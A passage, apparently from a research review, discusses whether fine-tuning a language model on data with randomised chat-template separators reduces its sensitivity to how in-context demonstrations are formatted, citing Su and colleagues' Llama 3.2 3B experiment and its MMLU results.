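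Both studies varied the question or the instruction, so neither shows whether such training would make a model less sensitive to the layout of demonstrations. Su and colleagues came closer to testing this by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on instruction data in which random characters replaced the usual line break in the chat template. They found no consistent benefit when they varied the separator between demonstrations. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on MMLU varied only from 57.0% to 58.1% across the 30 separators, so there was little sensitivity to remove. The training data also contained no demonstrations, which Su and colleagues suspect is why the method failed.
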